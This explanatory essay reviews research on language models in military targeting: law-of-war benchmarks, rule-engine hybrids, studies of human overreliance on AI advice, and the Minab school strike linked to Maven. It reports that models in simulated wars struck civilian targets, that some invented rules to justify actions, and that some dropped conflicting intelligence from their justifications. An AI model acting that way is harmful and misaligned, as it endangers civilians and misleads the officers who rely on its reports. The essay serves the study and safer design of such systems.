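*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on the Pentagon's law of war manual, a Marine Corps training text on rules of engagement and the US military's ethics regulation. Three language models drafted the questions from the exact text of each clause, and people then checked them. Of the 20 models with published scores, Mistral 7B scored lowest, at 81.1%, and Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o scored highest, at 95.4%. Refusals were rare, and no model declined more than nine questions.

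These are high scores, but the questions are easier than the decisions they represent. Each has three options, so guessing would get a third of them right. One question is about the main constraint on an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians. The correct option restates the rule that the harm must not be excessive compared with the military advantage. A model can choose it without being able to judge whether 15 deaths would be excessive in that case. Johns and colleagues found that models were weaker where they had to weigh competing values or apply proportionality under uncertainty. They also report that some models invented rules when asked to justify an action, a particularly serious fault in a system meant to cite rules.

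In *SALUTE*, Park, In and colleagues (2026) tested AI models' knowledge of published US doctrine and defence news, and trained a small model on this material. The small model has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. It answered 86% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 72% for the model they started from and 78% for a general model almost four times as large. GPT-5 scored 92%, but it had helped select the questions. On written answers, which another AI model graded, GPT-5 scored about 72 out of 100 and the specialised model about 65. Training on doctrine evidently helps a small model learn it, but the test contains no targeting decisions, so it cannot show whether the model would follow the doctrine it knows.

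### Tests of what models recommend

In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) came closer to the real task. They took 136 engagements from wars since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models in January and February 2026 what to do. The situations contained legal traps such as human shields, heritage sites and infrastructure that both civilians and soldiers use. Three specialists in military law turned the legal principles into checklists, which three AI judges used to mark the answers.

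| Model | Decisions that complied with the law | Applicable legal constraints the model mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82.2% | 78.3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 79.0% | 75.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 75.6% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 30.2% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 28.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 31.0% | 25.4% |

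The bottom three models are small enough to run on a laptop, so they are attractive for a vehicle or command post with no reliable connection. When Li and colleagues compressed Llama 3.2 3B further to save memory, its compliance fell from 31% to 7.5%.

Higher values in one column go with higher values in the other. Li and colleagues infer that models mostly break the law because they fail to identify that it applies, not because they identify it and violate it anyway. If so, making a model look for rules before it recommends anything should improve compliance. It did so slightly in the five models that could reason in writing first, raising their compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

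Contradictory intelligence did more damage. When conflicting reports replaced 40% of the tactical information, the quality of Claude Opus 4.6's decisions fell from 0.84 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1. The models tended to pick one version of events and ignore the other. A justification written on that basis could cite a real report and a real rule but omit the conflicting report.

All three AI judges were also among the models being tested. On a sample of 27 scenarios, models using the lawyers' checklists agreed with human experts about 89% of the time, so the gaps of three or four points at the top of the table may mean little. The gap between 92% and 31% is far too large for judging errors to explain.

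Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested models in simulated wars instead of on separate problems. In each of 90 simulations, one model played all six countries in a crisis for 14 turns. Each country could choose three actions per turn from a list of 30, which included strikes on a hospital and a refugee camp. LLaMA-3.1 attacked at least one purely civilian target in two-thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini-2.5 in a sixth. The models' strikes also became more harmful as the crises went on.

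Half of the actions on the list were strikes, which Drinkall concedes may have made the models more aggressive, and there were no human players for comparison. But the results show that a model can know the law and not act on it. GPT-4o, which shared first place in the ARMOR test, bombed civilian targets in about a third of its simulated wars.

### Why a score is not an error rate

Drinkall's results also show that a failure rate depends heavily on what is counted. Each simulation includes up to 252 actions, because six countries can each take up to three actions in each of 14 turns. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation. It failed in two-thirds of simulations, but in a little over 1% of actions. Neither rate predicts how often a targeting cell using the model would receive an unlawful recommendation.

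The number of violations depends just as much on how often legal traps arise. Claude Opus 4.6 failed about 8% of the traps in WARBENCH. At that rate, 1,000 real recommendations would include one or two violations if 20 of them involved a trap, and about 40 if 500 did. An enemy who knows that the software overlooks heritage sites may well make such traps more common by parking vehicles beside them.

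A benchmark also gives the model accurate facts, such as a written description that correctly identifies a school. In the field, the model might receive a blurred image and a database entry of unknown quality, which would tend to worsen its performance. A deployed system would also have access to the current rules, additional checks and human reviewers, which should improve performance. Nobody can work out the net effect from a test score. Buyers can still use the scores to compare models and, without a field trial, to reject bad ones, such as a model that complies with the law 31% of the time.

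The models tested in these four papers are also getting old. WARBENCH has the most recent, from the first weeks of 2026. The newest in ARMOR date from late 2025, and Drinkall's were no longer the best available when WARBENCH began. Developers have since released stronger models that none of the papers tests. These would probably score higher, but the older results give no basis for estimating by how much.

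### A model for the facts, a program for the rules

A hybrid design uses each component for what it does best, the language model for interpreting text and the rule engine for applying rules. For D-17, the language model would read the transcript of the call and the drone report, then fill in a form with the building, what was there, who reported it and when. The rule engine would then run the four rules on the completed form to determine whether the strike is permitted.

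As with a pure rule engine, the conclusion is guaranteed to follow from the encoded rules and the entries on the form. The entries can still be wrong. If the officer on the phone mentions a lorry that came "on Sunday", the model might enter Sunday as the date of the call. But the mistake would be in one labelled field, which an analyst could check against the transcript in seconds. The same mistake would be much harder to find in a page of fluent prose.

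Welfare offices have similar problems, which researchers can study openly. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) checked the reasons that California counties gave for decisions on food assistance. A language model translated the state's rules and the county's stated reason into logic, keeping the citation with each rule. A solver, a program that looks for contradictions, then tested whether the rules, the reason, the facts and the decision could all be true together.

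In one case, San Diego County had ended a person's benefits because their income was too high. The file listed monthly earnings of $728.11 and unemployment benefits of $1,950.30, a total of $2,678.41. The limit for a household of one was $2,082. The solver found the explanation consistent. When Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla changed the decision to "eligible" and left the reason unchanged, the solver reported a contradiction and cited section 63-409.111, the paragraph that sets the income limit.

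Across 50 cases, each in an original and a reversed version, the solver gave the right verdict about 98% of the time. It was worse at citing the right paragraph, scoring from 0.51 for income to 0.83 for citizenship on a 0-to-1 scale that penalises both missing and unnecessary citations. The reversed cases were also easy to catch because they paired a reason for refusal with an approval. The solver would not have caught a wrong figure in a consistent explanation.

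### Turning regulations into code

The obvious way to build a hybrid system for the military would be to write the rules by hand. In *Code-as-Auditor*, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026) tried having a language model write them. GPT-5 converted each provision of a regulation into code that set out when the provision applies, what counts as compliance and how it affects other provisions. A checking step scored the code and returned it for correction, up to ten times. For each case, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then answered simple questions about the facts with yes, no or unknown, and the code determined the verdict from those answers.

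In one Korean case, an agency outsourced the processing of facial images in June 2020 but did not publish the details until October 2021. A language model judging the case directly found no violation because the agency had disclosed the arrangement. The code separately checked whether people could have looked up the information at any time, as the law requires, and detected the 16-month gap. Rule 3 in the depot example is a similar condition and just as easy to overlook in prose.

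On average, though, the system's lead over a strong model was very small. On US telemarketing rules, the system was right 92.0% of the time, compared with 90.7% for GPT-5 on its own. On US tax law, it scored 82.7%, compared with 81.3% for GPT-5 Mini, the best of the ordinary models. Results on the tax questions varied by about three points between runs, which is more than the lead.

The comparison with Qwen2.5-7B is more impressive. That model scored 44.6% and 40.3% on its own, but with the code to guide it, it matched or slightly beat far larger models. Since the small models in WARBENCH broke the law most of the time, armed forces have a reason to put encoded rules around any small model they use in the field. WARBENCH also tested five models on judging the legality of decisions. Their judgments matched those of human experts 89% of the time with a checklist that lawyers had written in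 advance, compared with 71% without one, though the sample was small.

Two features of Code-as-Auditor would be dangerous in a targeting system. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that its checking step can confirm that the code is a well-formed procedure, but not that it preserves the meaning of the law. More checking did not fix this, and performance on the Korean privacy cases was 16 points lower after 14 rounds than after ten. A lawyer would have to read the code, or at least test it on cases with known answers.

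The other problem is how the system handles missing facts. When a fact is missing from the file, the system finds no violation, because a regulator has to prove its case. For a strike, the burden should instead be on showing that the strike is permitted. If nobody has checked whether D-17 is on the protected-sites list, the engine must not assume that it isn't. It should refuse to recommend the strike and tell the operator which check is missing.

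### The Fraunhofer reconnaissance study

A military version of these ideas appears in *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB. It describes three imagined scenarios with mock-up screens. Two of the scenarios build rules of engagement into the recommendations.

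In one example, the software helps an officer guard a camp. An airborne camera picks up a group of people moving towards the perimeter, but the software cannot determine whether they are playing, running or digging. The officer points a closer camera at them, and they turn out to be children at play. A rule engine recommends asking the local police to escort them away, in line with the mission's rules of engagement. Meanwhile, a truck with armed men turns towards the camp, and the engine recommends stronger measures. A specialist would have modelled the relevant rules and procedures before the mission.

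In the reconnaissance scenario, set in a city, an enemy armoured vehicle leaves a demilitarised zone and stops near a school. The operator asks a chat assistant whether the vehicle is now an eligible target. The assistant refers to the standing procedures and answers no, because of the school. A drone sent for a closer look finds wounded soldiers beside the vehicle, and the assistant again reports that there is no valid target. Elsewhere, a convoy passes a point where an attack would not endanger civilians. The assistant reports it as a valid target, and the operator verifies this and approves.

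To support such answers, Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB propose linking the rules to a catalogue of everything the sensors might observe, including types of vehicle, people who are civilian, wounded or young, and buildings such as schools and hospitals. Such catalogues are hard to build, so they suggest using retrieval and a language model for situations the catalogue does not cover. They warn that retrieved information may be outdated or wrong.

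The paper usefully shows where the rules of engagement would enter the software, but it contains no trial, so it cannot show how often the answers would be right. Its claim that alignment with the rules "guarantees informed decisions" at the camp goes too far, because the rules protect the school only if the system correctly identifies the building as a school. Mixing the methods also creates a new problem, because the assistant's citation can rest on a derivation when the catalogue covers a case but otherwise rests on a model's reading of a retrieved passage. Both kinds of citation would appear in the same chat window in the same friendly tone, so the display would need to mark which is which.

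### Words that need judgment

The four depot rules are easy to encode because they depend only on dates, a list and a number. Real rules contain terms such as "hostile intent", and the law forbids harm that is "excessive". Lawyers call such terms open-textured, meaning that they have clear cases but no definition settles all the others in advance.

Programmers can replace an open-textured term such as "hostile intent" with measurable conditions. They might count a person as showing hostile intent if that person is an armed adult within 300 metres and moving towards the camp. The engine would apply this definition perfectly and still be wrong about a farmer with a shotgun, or about an unarmed man directing mortar fire by phone. Its output might read "Rule 7, hostile intent: met", although it had established only that someone with a weapon walked 50 metres. A language model could judge intent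 in more kinds of case, but using one would give up the guarantee where it matters most.

A better option is to leave the judgment to a named person and record it as a timestamped fact, such as "hostile intent, assessed by Captain Meyer at 09:10 after two warnings". The engine can then apply the remaining rules, and a reader can see which input was a human judgment. However, the captain may not have time for this.

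"Excessive" is even harder, because it requires comparing two things that have no common unit. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) concluded that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to assess proportionality. Rule 4 in the depot example does not attempt it either. Its limit of five deaths determines who decides, not whether the deaths would be excessive. Three deaths might be too many for a few crates of rifle rounds, and eight might be lawful if the depot supplies the guns shelling a city. An operator who reads "three deaths, limit five" could easily assume that someone has already made that comparison.

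WARBENCH's lawyers used past cases to break proportionality down into a checklist. This makes the marking more consistent, but a strike can satisfy a checklist and still seem excessive to many lawyers. Even with the checklist, disproportionate force was the most common violation in the test, at 38% of all violations.

### Rules that conflict

Suppose the brigade adds a Rule 5 that obliges units to fire on any gun that is shelling friendly troops. The enemy then shells friendly troops from a gun in the yard of a school on the protected-sites list. Firing breaks Rule 2, and holding fire breaks Rule 5. An engine that vetoes every action that breaks a prohibition or leaves an obligation unmet would veto both. Worse, an engine with fewer safeguards could derive both "permitted" and "not permitted" and cite genuine rules for each, because in classical logic any statement follows from a contradiction.

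When legal rules conflict, higher law prevails over lower, and a specific rule usually prevails over a general one. A programmer can encode an order of priority, but choosing it may mean taking a side in a legal dispute, as with the hospital that the United States and NATO's doctrine would treat differently. If the software recommends firing on the gun and cites Rule 5, the justification should also show Rule 2 and the order of priority that overrode it. Otherwise the officer sees a valid citation and no sign that another rule weighed against firing.

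Conflicts like this can stay hidden because they appear only when particular facts coincide. Forty yes-or-no conditions can combine in more than a trillion ways, too many to review by hand. A solver can search for a combination in which two rules contradict each other, much as the California solver found explanations that contradicted the law. Staff could run that search before an operation and present the case of the school and the gun to the commander and the legal adviser while there is still time to discuss it.

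## When an explanation makes trust warranted

A justification prevents a wrong strike only if the person reading it can use it to tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Armed forces usually discuss this as a problem of trust. *Trusting AI* (Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues, 2023), a US Army War College study, recounts that Lieutenant General Michael Kurilla, then commander of the XVIII Airborne Corps, asked "How do I trust this system?" during exercises with new targeting software in 2020. Several experiments suggest that people trust software quite readily, and that it is harder to get them to stop when the software is wrong.

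### Good and bad reasons for trust

Trust in a system is blind when a person accepts its output without considering the evidence that it is right. Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's reliability in the case at hand, and warranted when the person has good evidence of that reliability. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) found in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* that researchers don't agree on a single set of definitions. The distinctions still matter because a person can have one kind of trust without another.

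Suppose software that identifies ammunition stores is almost always right in one district, and a captain there accepts everything it recommends because the vendor's presentation impressed her. Her trust matches the software's reliability, but only by luck. If an update makes the software less reliable, she will keep accepting its recommendations, because her trust was never based on its performance.

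A major in the next district has studied the software's good test results and relies on it as much as they justify. The enemy then starts stacking empty shell crates outside bakeries without the staff noticing. The major had good reasons for his trust, but it is now too high.

Evidence also warrants trust only under the conditions it covers. Pfaff and colleagues note that an image classifier trained on tanks in the desert will probably make mistakes when a tank is partly covered in snow.

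Whether trust is warranted also depends on what people trust a system to do. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (Wood, 2026) borrows a distinction between performance trust, which concerns whether something is capable and reliable, and moral trust, which concerns whether it is sincere and ethical. A targeting system might reliably find enemy vehicles but take no account of the civilians standing next to them. Its test record would warrant trusting it to find vehicles, but not to recommend strikes.

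### Counting the mistakes that get through

Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong recommendations that people accept. Underreliance is the share of correct recommendations that they reject.

If a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong, reviewers who catch ten of the wrong ones let 40 go forward, an overreliance rate of 80%. If they catch 25, the rate is 50%. If they catch 45, five go forward and the rate is 10%.

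Suppose the reviewers who catch 45 errors also reject 95 correct recommendations, an underreliance rate of 10%. They judged 900 of the 1,000 cases correctly. Someone who approved everything without looking would have judged 950 correctly. By simple accuracy the careful reviewers did worse, although they let through five wrong strikes instead of 50. Anyone comparing ways of reviewing recommendations therefore needs both rates and a view on how much worse it is to hit the wrong building than to miss or delay a lawful target.

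Reviewing also takes time, and because nobody knows in advance which 50 recommendations are wrong, staff have to review all 1,000. The shares of errors caught in this table are invented, but the hours follow from the arithmetic:

| Minutes per review | Staff hours for 1,000 reviews | Share of errors caught | Wrong recommendations accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 20% | 40 |
| 10 | 167 | 60% | 20 |
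| 30 | 500 | 90% | 5 |

Extending reviews of 1,000 recommendations from ten minutes each to thirty takes 333 more hours and catches 15 more errors, or about 22 hours per additional error. Few people would consider that too long to spend preventing a strike on the wrong building, but a headquarters may not have the hours. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the XVIII Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched a targeting cell from the Iraq war with only twenty people instead of more than two thousand. Twenty people on ten-hour shifts provide 200 staff hours a day. Ten-minute reviews would take about 167 of those hours, leaving 33 for all their other work. Thirty-minute reviews would take 500 hours, or two and a half days.

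People are usually under pressure to rely on the machine (the top row of the table). Pfaff and colleagues argue that when two similarly equipped forces are targeting each other, the one that completes the targeting process faster wins, which inclines people to accept the extra risk of relying on the machine.

An explanation can save a lot of this time if it helps reviewers see where errors are likely. Suppose it helped them pick out 200 suspicious recommendations that contained 40 of the 50 errors. They could spend thirty minutes on each of those and one minute on each of the rest. This would take about 113 hours and, at the catch rates in the table, let 12 errors through, which is both faster and safer than spending ten minutes on every recommendation.

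### Experiments with explanations

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help in this way. They recruited 1,626 people online for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering logic questions from the American law school admission test. An AI recommended an answer and showed how confident it was. Some participants also saw an explanation. The researchers chose questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate, because otherwise people could do well by relying on whichever was more accurate.

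On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. With the AI's recommendation and confidence, people reached 89%. When an explanation also highlighted the most influential words, they reached 88%, which was not significantly different. The overall result was the same on the other two tasks. Explanations tended to raise accuracy when the AI was right and, for the beer reviews and logic questions, to lower it when the AI was wrong. These two effects roughly cancelled out.

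The logic questions are the closest to a written justification for a strike. No software at the time could explain them well, so the researchers wrote the explanations themselves. For correct answers, they condensed explanations from a test preparation book. For wrong answers, they made up a supporting argument in the same style. When the AI recommended a wrong answer, participants read a competent argument for it. Many found it convincing, as an officer might find a language model's fluent rationale for a bad target.

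Bansal and colleagues also tried showing an argument for the second-best answer whenever the AI's confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their final answers did not become significantly more accurate. People may have become suspicious without being able to work out the right answer.

Other researchers have tried to change how people read explanations. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and replace it. A simulated AI made suggestions with explanations but failed to recognise the right ingredient in a quarter of the meals. Some participants saw its suggestion at once, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The researchers call these three requirements cognitive forcing functions because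 they push people to think for themselves.

When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to replace, the results were:

| Condition | Followed the AI's wrong choice | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion and explanation shown at once | 64% | 8% |
| Participants made to think first | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | no suggestion to follow | 49% |

Making people think first helped, but on the meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI. Across all meals, the AI raised the share of correct choices from 42% to about 57%. A commander who looked only at the average would miss the harm done when the AI was wrong.

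Participants also did worse on the cases the AI got wrong when they liked and trusted the system more. This complicates procurement, because officers who try out two designs might well ask for the one that misleads them more often.

### Checking has to be easier than redoing

Effort may explain why the explanations in these studies did so little. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that people consider how much effort checking an explanation takes when deciding whether to check it. Checking an explanation of a logic question takes nearly as much thought as answering the question, so many people skip it and accept the recommendation. If checking became much easier than doing the task, more people should check.

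Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. In the first study, half the participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, this path went through a wall.

The highlighted path reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, which were grids of 50 by 50 squares, but not in small and medium ones. Solving a maze that large alone is slow, but it is easy to follow a line and see whether it crosses a wall. In further studies, explanations that were harder to use, such as a path written out as "left, up, right", reduced overreliance less. Paying people more for correct answers also reduced it, which suggests that overreliance is partly a choice about effort rather than a fixed weakness.

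An explanation therefore helps when checking it is easier than redoing the task. The mazes also met a second condition, that every wrong answer came with a visible fault. If the AI had highlighted a flawless path through an out-of-date map of the maze, participants could have checked every step and still chosen the wrong exit.

The experiment used a maze task and online participants with little at stake, so its result may not carry over to war. But the result explains why explanations failed in the other experiments, and it suggests what designers could measure: how long officers take to check a justification, how long the same officers take to reach a decision without the justification, and how many planted errors the check exposes.

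### Deciding whether to kill

If people defer to machines partly because checking is hard, they should defer most when they cannot check at all. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) created such a situation in a simulated drone war and reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. Participants saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

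The robot introduced itself as fallible, and its opinions were random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58% of the time in the first experiment (135 people) and 67% in the second (423 people). In the first experiment, their initial answers were right 72% of the time, but accuracy fell to 54% when the robot disagreed. In the second, it fell from 65% to 41%, which is worse than chance. A robot that looked like a person had only slightly more influence than a machine that displayed its answer in a text box.

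These participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues say the task does not resemble real targeting. But it does resemble a common situation in a headquarters, where an officer vaguely remembers an image, can't view it again, and sees that the software's output contradicts that first impression. People who were less sure of their initial answer were more likely to give it up. Those who switched didn't become much more confident afterward, so many seem to have deferred without being convinced.

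### What military experience changes

Until recently, almost all of this evidence came from civilians. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a task closer to military work. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, randomly right or wrong, from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

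After receiving AI advice, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI had a 20% likelihood of changing their answer. The likelihood was 25% among people with a moderate amount and 16% among those with the most. Because the advice was random, these figures measure how easily people defer, not how often the AI misled them. They suggest that a short introductory course on AI could make officers more deferential before longer training made them less so.

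Kahn and colleagues ran the same task in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The comparison covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against a guide to wings and tails. When the AI was wrong, cadets switched to its answer about 8% of the time and civilians about 18%, after adjusting for differences such as age, knowledge of AI and practice scores.

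This is the best evidence so far that military users may resist bad advice better than the public, but it doesn't show that military training is the reason. The two groups answered three years apart, and the cadets were much better at the task, correctly identifying 77% of aircraft in practice compared with 52% for the civilians. The adjustment accounts for practice scores but not for the other differences between West Point cadets and civilians. The check was also easy because the guide contained the answer.

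Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials. That figure probably overstates their distrust. The 516 trials counted for the cadets are close to the roughly 524 easy rounds with AI advice expected from 236 people, so the count seems to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

### When a rule citation is easy to check

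None of these experiments showed officers a recommendation that cited a rule. The nearest evidence comes from studies of ordinary language models. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) summarises a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues (a different group from the one that built Code-as-Auditor). Explanations from a language model made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, but people told the two apart better when they had a source to check or noticed an inconsistency in the explanation. This is encouraging for citations, but citing a rule may help less, because a source can often settle a general question, while a paragraph of the rules of engagement cannot show what is inside a warehouse.

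Depot D-17 is a case where the condition holds. An officer can check Rule 3 in seconds by subtracting the time of the intercepted call from the time of the decision. Without the justification, the officer would first have to find the call among thousands of others. Checking the quoted rule against the current orders is just as quick if the screen links to them. Opening the drone image takes a little longer, but far less time than searching all the recent imagery of the district.

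Other checks take as much work with an explanation as without one. Somebody still has to collect new intelligence to confirm that nobody has moved into the building since the image was taken. Somebody also has to repeat the search to look for omitted reports, and the officer still has to judge proportionality from the beginning.

A rule citation therefore makes only some errors easier to find. Suppose that, of the 50 wrong recommendations, 20 misapply a rule and 30 apply the right rule to a false fact that the justification does not reveal. An officer who checks every citation perfectly will catch the first 20 but accept the other 30, an overreliance rate of 60%. Spending more time on the citations will not reduce that rate.

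A citation could also be worse than none if officers who have checked the paragraph and the dates feel that they have checked the target. Bansal's participants were more likely to accept wrong answers that came with an explanation, and a paragraph number carries more authority than an anonymous argument about a logic question.

The researchers described some advisers to the cadets as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still being in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from the first kind and 4.6% after advice from the second. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of good calibration, because in real life a tested system deserves more trust. But in the experiment, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. It still nearly doubled how often the cadets changed their answers, and the words "in accordance with Rule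 14(b)" might do the same.

It is not yet known how citations affect officers' acceptance of wrong recommendations, but armed forces could find out with an inexpensive experiment. They could give three groups of officers the same recommendations, the first with no citations, the second with correct citations, and the third with citations to real paragraphs that do not apply, and count how many wrong recommendations each group accepted. If the third group accepted more than the first, the citations would be doing harm.

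Designers can also make the useful checks harder to skip. Following Buçinca and colleagues, the software could ask the officer to record what the drone image shows before it displays the recommendation. Lumbroso proposes stating, with every important choice, the condition that would have reversed it. For D-17, the justification might add, "If the call of 12 May refers to a different building, only one source remains and the rules do not permit the strike." This directs the officer to a specific doubt that somebody can investigate. An officer with one minute would do better to spend it on that doubt than on rereading the justification.

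### Evidence without a recommendation

The computer scientist Tim Miller thinks the trouble with explainable AI starts when a system makes a recommendation. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends with good judgment. Bluster always says what the right answer is and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it, then does the same for any alternative you raise. Most explainable AI works like Bluster, and Miller wants software that works like Prudence.

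This approach is called hypothesis-driven decision support. An officer would enter a hypothesis, such as "D-17 is an ammunition depot", and the software would list the evidence for and against it but never advise a strike. The intercepted call and the image of soldiers unloading shells would be listed as evidence for this hypothesis, and a picture of washing lines in the yard as evidence against it. The officer could then try "D-17 is a shelter for displaced families" and see how the same material bears on that hypothesis.

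Miller bases this on research into how experts decide. They tend to use intuition to identify a few likely possibilities, then look for evidence for and against each. A recommendation interrupts this process by fixing attention on one possibility, and a conventional explanation adds to the problem by giving evidence only for that possibility.

For targeting, the method's main advantage is that it addresses part of the omission problem, because software that must also present the evidence against a hypothesis has to at least search for it. The method would also remove the simplest form of overreliance, because the software makes no recommendation for an officer to approve without scrutiny.

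This approach can still fail in other ways. The software still selects and ranks the evidence, so an image that it fails to recognise will not appear on either side. An officer who already wants to strike may enter one hypothesis, read the first column and stop. Miller's paper also proposes a framework but does not test it. When he asked an audience of more than 100 people which friend they would prefer, only three chose Bluster. But Buçinca's participants preferred the designs that misled them most, so people's preferences are a poor guide to how well a design works.

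Miller limits the proposal to infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes and enough time to explore. Deliberate targets meet those conditions, but a vehicle that will leave in ten minutes does not, and neither does a system that produces 1,000 recommendations a day. Much of the appeal of military decision support is that it suggests targets nobody had thought of, and software that only tests hypotheses officers already have loses that benefit. As a compromise, the software could nominate places worth examining without proposing what to do about them, and officers could then test hypotheses about each place.

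### Handlers and long experience

Wood proposes experience as an alternative to explanation. In his 2026 paper, he develops the earlier comparison with combat dogs into a general proposal called humans-as-handlers. He argues that people who work with opaque AI in war should see themselves as handlers, not users. A user follows instructions for a tool, whereas a handler knows a particular animal and is answerable for what it does. Wood thinks this view makes responsibility easier to trace. He accepts that machines differ from dogs in many ways and treats the comparison as a starting point. He thinks people might eventually see these systems as collaborators.

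The proposal has an advantage over explanation when time is short. A handler who has seen a system fail on cloudy mornings can become suspicious at a glance. In the arithmetic above, such a handler can pick out the 200 recommendations that deserve half an hour each.

Some of that knowledge can come from other people's experience. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 2008 study of an aid for identifying friend and foe in combat. Participants who knew the aid's reliability trusted and relied on it more than those who didn't. A good test record can therefore correct underreliance in someone who has never used the system. But it can't show which of today's recommendations is wrong, and neither can experience unless the handler has found out how earlier recommendations turned out.

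Working with an adviser for a long time can also create trust that the experience does not support. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months with an adviser that helped them gather intelligence and validate targets in a realistic command exercise. The adviser was a robot with a human face for 41 cadets and a person for the other 21. Afterwards, each cadet faced an imaginary war in which they had to choose how many soldiers and how many civilians to sacrifice.

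The adviser first recommended the option with the fewest total deaths, which sacrificed all the civilians. Thirty of the 62 cadets changed their answer. The adviser then recommended protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed their answer again. The robot adviser had about as much influence as the human one, changing 49% of first answers compared with 48%.

The dilemma has no agreed right answer, so this was not overreliance in the strict sense. No group answered twice without advice, and none had only just met its adviser, so we can't tell how much of the effect came from the three months. But the cadets had seen the adviser handle intelligence, not moral choices, and some cited trust in their teammate as a reason for their decision. In Wood's terms, they may have let performance trust turn into moral trust. A targeting officer could make the same mistake by concluding that software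 which has found forty real depots must also be right that striking the forty-first is worth three lives.

Exercises could give officers some of the feedback they rarely get in war. Staff could run the software on sites whose contents they already know, plant wrong recommendations among the right ones, and tell each officer afterwards which recommendations they had accepted. This would measure the officer's overreliance and underreliance on that system. Staff would have to repeat the exercise after each major update.

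## The Minab school strike and the facts behind a justification

A justification that cites a rule also depends on facts that are true and current. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. American military records still listed the building as a facility of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Planners were using the Maven Smart System, and Bloomberg has reported that the system recommended the site.

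### What Maven combines

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to the armed forces. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir became the main contractor. The project produced a software platform called the Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes a single map-based screen that combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents. In 2024, the version used by US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, drew on 179 data sources.

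Maven's image-recognition models search the video and satellite feeds and draw yellow boxes around possible targets, which analysts are supposed to check. A user can then pick a target, compare the available ways to strike it by distance, fuel and time, and order the attack from the same screen. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and the project's founding director, recalls that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the war's first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before.

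The error at Minab seems to have started in one of the target databases that people maintain and Maven draws on, rather than in Maven's image recognition. Image recognition is still an obvious weak point. According to Pentagon figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Katie Livingstone repeated in Air Force Times in March 2026, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather.

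### The report of machine-written legal justifications

Livingstone's article also describes the language model Claude as ranking targets inside Maven and "drafting automated legal justifications for each strike along the way". If this is right, the US military has already used something like the proposed rule-citing justifications on a very large scale. The article gives no source for the claim, although it attributes many of its other facts to named news organisations. In fuller descriptions of Maven, the language model does a different job.

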